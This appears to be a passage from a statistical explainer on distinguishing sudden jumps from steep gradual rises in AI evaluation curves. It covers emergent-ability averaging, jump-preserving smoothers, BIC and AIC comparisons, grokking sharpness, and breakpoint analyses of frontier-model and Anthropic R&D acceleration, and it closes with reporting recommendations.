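Averages can also create an apparent threshold. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) sorted test questions by difficulty. On six multiple-choice tasks with reported emergent abilities, performance on hard questions first fell with model size and then rose. On easy questions it rose, fell and then improved steadily. The invented scores below, for equal numbers of easy and hard questions, show how these trends can cancel.

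| Model, smallest to largest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 40 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 56 | 66 |
| Hard questions | 24 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 38 |
| All questions | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 41 | 52 |

The total stays at 32 for the first four models and then climbs, even though both groups change throughout. The climb begins with a change in slope, not a jump, although it could look like a jump if the developer had tested only the fourth and sixth models.

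Wu and Lo use this pattern to forecast when the total will start rising. Using models below the threshold, they fit a degree-5 polynomial to the easy questions and a degree-2 polynomial to the hard ones, then combine the two forecasts. Each polynomial covers all those models at once, whereas LOESS makes many local fits, each to nearby points.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula. A degree-2 polynomial is a parabola, which always turns around somewhere. If performance on hard questions is falling but levelling off, the fitted parabola will predict a recovery whether or not one is coming. A degree-5 polynomial has six adjustable constants and can swing sharply just beyond the data, in the range being forecast.

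Sorting the questions can also distort the pattern, because Wu and Lo rank difficulty using the same models below the threshold. Some questions will be placed in the hard group partly because those models happened to do badly on them. Larger models, which weren't used in the sorting, would tend to do better on such questions even without a real change in ability. The opposite would happen to some easy questions. Ranking the questions with a separate set of models would remove this effect.

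The evidence is also limited to certain tests and metrics. The U-shape is not clear with ordinary accuracy, and the pattern is absent on ARC and HellaSwag. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that the method identifies difficulty levels and thresholds in retrospect, which may limit its use on new tasks. Cancelling trends are a plausible explanation for some apparent thresholds, but the forecasts need testing on models other than those used to sort the questions or choose the polynomials.

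## How can a jump be told from a steep but gradual rise?

Only measurements spaced more closely than the rise itself can distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Statistical methods can show where to take those measurements, and some avoid the blurring that LOESS causes. For frontier models ordered by release date, nobody can add measurements between releases, so analysts look for a break in slope instead. The evidence for faster progress since 2024 is much stronger than the evidence for any particular break date.

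### Fitting each side separately

To avoid mixing scores from both sides of a jump, Gijbels describes an estimator that fits three straight lines at every checkpoint.

1. Fit one line to the scores on the left, one to the scores on the right, and one to the whole window. Note the height of each line at the checkpoint.
2. For each line, calculate the misfit, which is the weighted mean of the squared residuals.
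3. Subtract the smaller of the two one-sided misfits from the misfit of the centred line.
4. If the difference is no more than a threshold u, keep the centred height. Otherwise, use the height from the side with the smaller misfit.

Suppose 12 checkpoints score 25, 27, 24, 26, 23, 25, 55, 56, 54, 53, 57 and 55. The table shows the three fits on either side of the jump. Each fit uses equal weights and three neighbours on each side.

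| Line | Height at checkpoint 6 | Misfit | Height at checkpoint 7 | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 24.5 | 1.3 | 45.6 | 74.7 |
| Centred | 37.6 | 59.8 | 41.7 | 64.9 |
| Right | 34.3 | 72.5 | 55.7 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 10, the estimator uses the left line at checkpoint 6 and the right line at checkpoint 7, so the curve rises from 24.5 to 55.7. The centred line alone would show a gain of only 4 points there. Both one-sided fits here include the checkpoint itself, whereas Gijbels leaves it out of the left fit. With so few scores, leaving it out would mean that the left fit at checkpoint 7 did not reflect the jump, and the choice of side would depend on noise.

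A second run rises steeply over several checkpoints, with scores of 25, 27, 25, 28, 28, 36, 44, 51, 52, 52, 57 and 55. The difference in step 3 is about 3 at checkpoint 6 and 5 at checkpoint 7, compared with 59 and 64 in the first run, so the estimator keeps the centred line and draws a slope. A faster rise or a wider window would increase the difference, and the estimator could then draw a jump even if the rise was gradual. A jump in its output therefore shows only that the rise was short compared with the window.

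The threshold also limits which jumps the method can preserve. With equal weights and many scores, a jump of size d in the middle of the window adds d²/16 to the misfit of the centred line, so a jump must be four times the noise's standard deviation just to double it. A lower threshold would catch smaller jumps, but noise would more often trigger a one-sided fit, whose variance can be eight times that of the centred fit. The method helps little at the newest checkpoint because there are no later scores to fit.

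A simpler detector subtracts the average score to the left of a checkpoint from the average to the right. Qiu shows why this fails on a sloping curve. With parabola-shaped weights that reach h checkpoints to each side, a steady slope of b points per checkpoint adds 0.75bh to the difference. If the score climbs 2 points per checkpoint and h is 10, the difference is 15 points even where there is no jump. In one of Qiu's noise-free examples, a downward jump on a steeply rising line produced a smaller signal than most points without a jump.

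Extending a straight line from each side to the checkpoint removes the effect of the slope, but the difference between the two lines is noisier than the difference between two averages. Qiu says its variance is about twice as large, although the general formula in the same paper gives 3.75 times. In Qiu's simulations, comparing averages detected the jump more often when the curve was nearly flat and the noise was heavy, while comparing lines worked better on steep curves.

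### Comparing a step, a line and an S-curve

Another approach is to fit several formulas to the whole curve and ask which describes it best. A formula with more adjustable numbers usually fits more closely even if the extra numbers mean nothing, so the comparison has to penalise them. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, and k is the number of adjustable numbers. Lower is better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges 2 for each adjustable number instead of ln n.

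A straight line has two parameters, a step has three (its two levels and its location), and an S-curve has four (the same three plus its steepness). The table gives the BIC for the two invented runs.

| Run | Line | Step | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 53.9 | 13.6 | 16.1 |
| Steep rise | 36.2 | 40.1 | 16.0 |

In the second run, the S-curve is clearly the best fit. It takes 3.6 checkpoints to climb from 10% to 90% of the gain, and several scores lie on the slope. In the first run, the step and the S-curve both fit better than the line. The step's BIC is better than the S-curve's by 2.5, which is exactly the penalty for the S-curve's one extra parameter. The steepest S-curves fit the scores as well as the step does, so BIC favours the step only because it is simpler, and there is no evidence against a rise that took half a checkpoint.

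BIC also penalizes the search for a step too little, because it counts the step's location as one adjustable number however many locations the analyst tried. Suppose 12 scores consist only of noise around a flat line. A step at any one location will get a better BIC than the flat line about 5% of the time. With 11 possible locations, the chance that at least one step does so is higher, up to about 50%.

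There are two common ways to correct for this. The simpler one is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of locations. For a 5% error rate and 11 locations, each test must reach 0.45%, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.84 standard errors. This is too strict when neighbouring locations share most of their data. The other is to fit the smooth curve, simulate about a thousand runs from it with realistic noise, and search each run for its best step. If adding the best step improves the fit more in the real data than in 95% of the simulated runs, the search alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The simulated noise should include any carry-over from one checkpoint to the next.

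### Retesting around a suspected jump

A developer who suspects a jump can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the checkpoints on either side the same new set of questions. The developer chose the location before seeing the new answers, so the result needs no correction for the search.

The simplest test uses only the questions that one checkpoint got right and the other got wrong. If ability hasn't changed, an answer is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose 12 of 200 answers improved and 2 got worse. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 1.3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence of a change if the questions were new, but on the original questions, the cut-off would be 0.45% because 11 gaps had been searched, and the result would not meet it.

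A successful retest confirms the gain, but showing that it was sudden requires testing checkpoints in between. Suppose the scores at steps 3,000 and 4,000 are 24 and 55, and the developer saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. The developer can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the gain, and so on. Seven tests are enough to trace a jump to a single 10-step interval. If the rise is gradual, the search soon finds an intermediate score, such as 40. On a 200-question test, this is at least three standard errors from both end scores, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Repeated tests of that checkpoint would establish whether the intermediate score is real.

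Either result gives only an upper limit on how long the gain took. The data can show that it took at most 10 steps, for example, but not that it was instantaneous. If the developer saved no checkpoints inside the gap, resuming training from the last checkpoint before it and saving more often may lower that limit, although the new run may not follow the old one exactly.

More training runs help show whether the jump is a regular feature of this kind of training. If five out of five runs with different seeds jump, the true share of runs that jump could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If ten out of ten jump, that lower limit rises to 74%. When every run jumps at the same step, the developer should check whether the training data or the learning rate changed there.

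### Putting a number on sharpness

Researchers have measured sharpness most directly in grokking, where a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit the same S-shaped formula to the accuracy on both sets of examples:

accuracy = a × erf(s(t − t*)) + b

Here, erf is the error function, a standard S-curve that runs from −1 to 1. The jump time t* is the midpoint of the rise, and s is the sharpness of the rise. For a test on which guessing scores 50%, a is 1/4 and b is 3/4. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes a time of 1.81/s, so doubling s halves that time.

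Miller and colleagues measure sharpness in two ways. The first is the steepest slope of the accuracy curve for new examples. The second divides that slope by the steepest slope for training examples, so that slow and fast learners can be compared. They applied both measures to a simplified mathematical model of learning and to small networks learning parity, which means telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. In the parity networks, adding irrelevant bits to the input delayed grokking, the late improvement on new examples. In both settings, the transition generally became less sharp as the delay grew, so a long wait before an improvement does not mean the improvement will be abrupt.

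Fitting a curve uses all the scores, so the result is less sensitive to noise than the largest gain between two checkpoints. A poor fit is also a sign that the formula is wrong. But if the whole rise falls between two tests Δ apart, the data show only that s is at least about 1.8/Δ.

Other formulas build in a sharp corner. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to forecast when a future model would start to beat guessing on a task. They describe performance as

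performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on general text. Performance stays at B until the loss falls to E, then climbs in a straight line. To estimate E for models that can't yet do the task, they gave small models extra training on it, which made the climb begin at a higher loss. They varied the amount of extra training and extrapolated back to almost none. On four standard tests, the forecasts came within 0.1 of the true E, measured in the usual units of loss, and in some cases the method worked with a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point.

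This is a useful forecast, but the fit can't show that performance has a corner. Suppose a score rises with the square of the fall in loss, which is a smooth curve. With evenly spaced data, the best fit of the formula still places a corner a third of the way along the data range and explains 98.8% of the variation. If the data cover twice the range, the corner moves twice as far out. A corner that shifts as models are added therefore suggests that the true curve bends gradually. Snell and colleagues chose the formula because it gives a definite starting point, and they note that earlier work had described performance well with a smooth exponential curve.

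### Warnings with a stated false-alarm rate

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) tested a way to warn of a jump before it happens. They used small language-model-style networks learning modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like hours on a clock. At each step, they recorded the probability that the network gave to the right answer on each of 100 training examples. They summarised the spread of those probabilities, then checked how well a simple linear model could reproduce its changes over a short stretch of training. An alarm went off when the linear model's error exceeded ten times the run's usual level in two consecutive stretches.

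The test used 17 runs with new seeds, 5 of which grokked. Its results include the share of transitions caught, the false alarms and the warning time.

| Rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the usual level, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

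Under the middle rule, six of the ten alarms were false, even though the underlying signal was good at ranking grokking runs above other runs (it scored 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The median warning time counts only the successful alarms and is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps.

On a second group of runs, which reused earlier seeds, the same rule caught no transitions and gave no false alarms. Wang and colleagues describe this as sensitivity to the choice of seeds and do not claim to have a general early-warning method. Their reporting is more useful to evaluators than the alarm itself, because anyone choosing a threshold can see what they would give up for a longer warning.

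### Breaks in the trend of frontier models

Qiu found that detectors designed for jumps hardly notice a break in slope, and that comparing the slopes on either side works much better.

Looking for a break requires a scale that covers several years, but most benchmarks are informative only for the short time when models' scores are not close to 0% or 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, which gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve as the model's capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty.

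To look for a break, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that set a new record, which left 17 points. It then fitted

index = a + bt + c × max(t − τ, 0)

where t is the release date, τ is the date of the break, and c is the change in slope. After trying 5,000 dates, it chose 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, which Epoch AI summarises as a 90% acceleration. When it resampled the data, the 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

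Epoch AI compared the broken line only with a straight one and left testing for smooth acceleration to later work. The table adds a parabola fitted to the same 17 published data points. Its slope rises steadily from about 6 to 16 points a year.

| Curve | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Broken line | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The broken line still has the best AIC, but its lead over the parabola is only 2.5, or about 1 after the standard correction for small samples. Neither figure fully accounts for the search for the break date. These data are much stronger evidence that progress accelerated than that it accelerated suddenly.

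The early points also fit poorly with a steady pace. Between December 2021 and March 2022, the record rose by almost 15 points, from DeepMind's Gopher to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It then rose by less than 9 points over the next two years. The slope of 8.3 averages this leap and the near-plateau that followed. Epoch AI also warns that some of the early capability estimates are very uncertain.

### Why one break can misdescribe a gradual acceleration

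A broken line puts the whole change of pace on one date. If the pace rises steadily and the points are evenly spaced, the best-fitting break falls exactly in the middle of the period, even though nothing special happened then. The first segment's slope matches the true pace a quarter of the way through the period, and the second's matches the true pace three quarters of the way through. Epoch AI's break date is a little over four months after the middle of its record-setting points, so a steady acceleration would produce a similar result.

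One check is to refit the broken line as new models appear. A real break should stay near the same date, while an artefact of steady acceleration should keep moving towards the middle of the longer date range. Choosing between the broken line and the parabola also affects forecasts, because the broken line implies that the latest pace will continue, whereas the parabola implies that it will keep rising.

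Combining groups with different growth rates can produce a gradual acceleration too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from the revenue of frontier AI companies. Their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026. OpenAI has been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. The total speeds up as Anthropic's share of it grows, even if neither company's growth rate changes. A broken line fitted to the total would still put a breakpoint at a particular date, although no sudden change happened then.

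Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures: the capabilities index, a mathematics index, a programming-based test called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The study fitted each curve using only the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. Overly flexible curves usually predict badly, so this method penalises them directly.

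Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. Across those three, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The change was therefore both a jump in level and a break in slope, which a continuous broken line can't represent. Several smooth curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. Epoch AI also repeated its analysis with daily values so that a burst of model releases would not count as faster progress.

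METR's time horizon shows how uncertain a break date can be. An independent analyst fitted straight and broken lines to the logarithm of the horizon, then refitted them a few thousand times, leaving out a random 20% of the points each time. The broken line was clearly better by BIC. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI put the break in the same measure in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, so reasoning models are a plausible cause of the break if it came in October, but an unlikely one if it came that spring.

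Dropping points and refitting is a good test of whether the result depends on a few models. But every refit compares the same two shapes, so even if all the refits agreed, they would not rule out a smooth curve of another shape.

### How soon a faster pace would show

In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, which would be early enough to matter for safety policy. However, the simulations used a single break, and Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more continuous and need other methods to detect.

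A change of pace may also take longer to confirm in real data. The figures for the April 2024 fit imply that record-setting models typically lie about 2.8 points from the broken line. If the pace doubled from 15.5 points a year, the index would be 3.9 points above the old trend after three months. One or two new models would not be convincing evidence of the change, although many releases in that period would help. Even with 19 months of later data, the 90% interval for the date of the April 2024 break is 17 months wide.

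The newest measurements can be the least certain. METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes. For OpenAI's o3, released seven months earlier, the interval is 46 to 163 minutes. METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

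### A step or a faster slope at Anthropic?

The distinction between a jump and a break became important in November 2026, when METR published its study of whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the trend measure METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

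The spread across methods is wider than the statistical interval, so the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of analysis. All the estimates are above 1, which supports some acceleration, but a rate of 1.1 would have very different consequences from a rate of 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding unreleased internal models makes a single step hard to defend and favours a steeper slope. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

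More data after the change can distinguish a single jump from a faster pace. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. Six months after the change, a single jump of 7.5 points and a doubling of the pace both leave the index 7.5 points above the old trend. After a year, the index is still 7.5 points above the trend if it jumped, but 15 points above if the pace doubled. Scores from internal models help because they extend the series and fill the gaps between public releases.

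The published trend is also only part of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That conclusion has to rest on evidence other than the shape of the curve, because even a well-established break wouldn't show what caused it.

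### What to report

Anyone who publishes a smoothed evaluation curve or claims a jump or break can let readers check the result by reporting the following.

1. **Raw points.** Plot every measured score behind the curve, and publish the values. Note any change in questions, prompts, hardware or marking.
2. **Intervals.** Show a 95% interval for each score, and say whether it covers only the choice of questions or also random answering and fluctuation between checkpoints.
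3. **Window size.** Name the smoother and give its window both in training steps and in number of points, along with the degree of the local fit and any outlier rounds.
4. **Several windows.** Repeat the analysis with the window halved and doubled. Report how the size, date and steepness of the change vary.
5. **The gap and the alternatives.** State the two measurements between which the gain occurred, compare a step with an S-curve and a smooth trend, and say how many locations the search covered. For a trend across models, refit it without some of the points and again when new models appear.
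6. **Number of runs.** Plot each run separately, and state how many showed the change and when.
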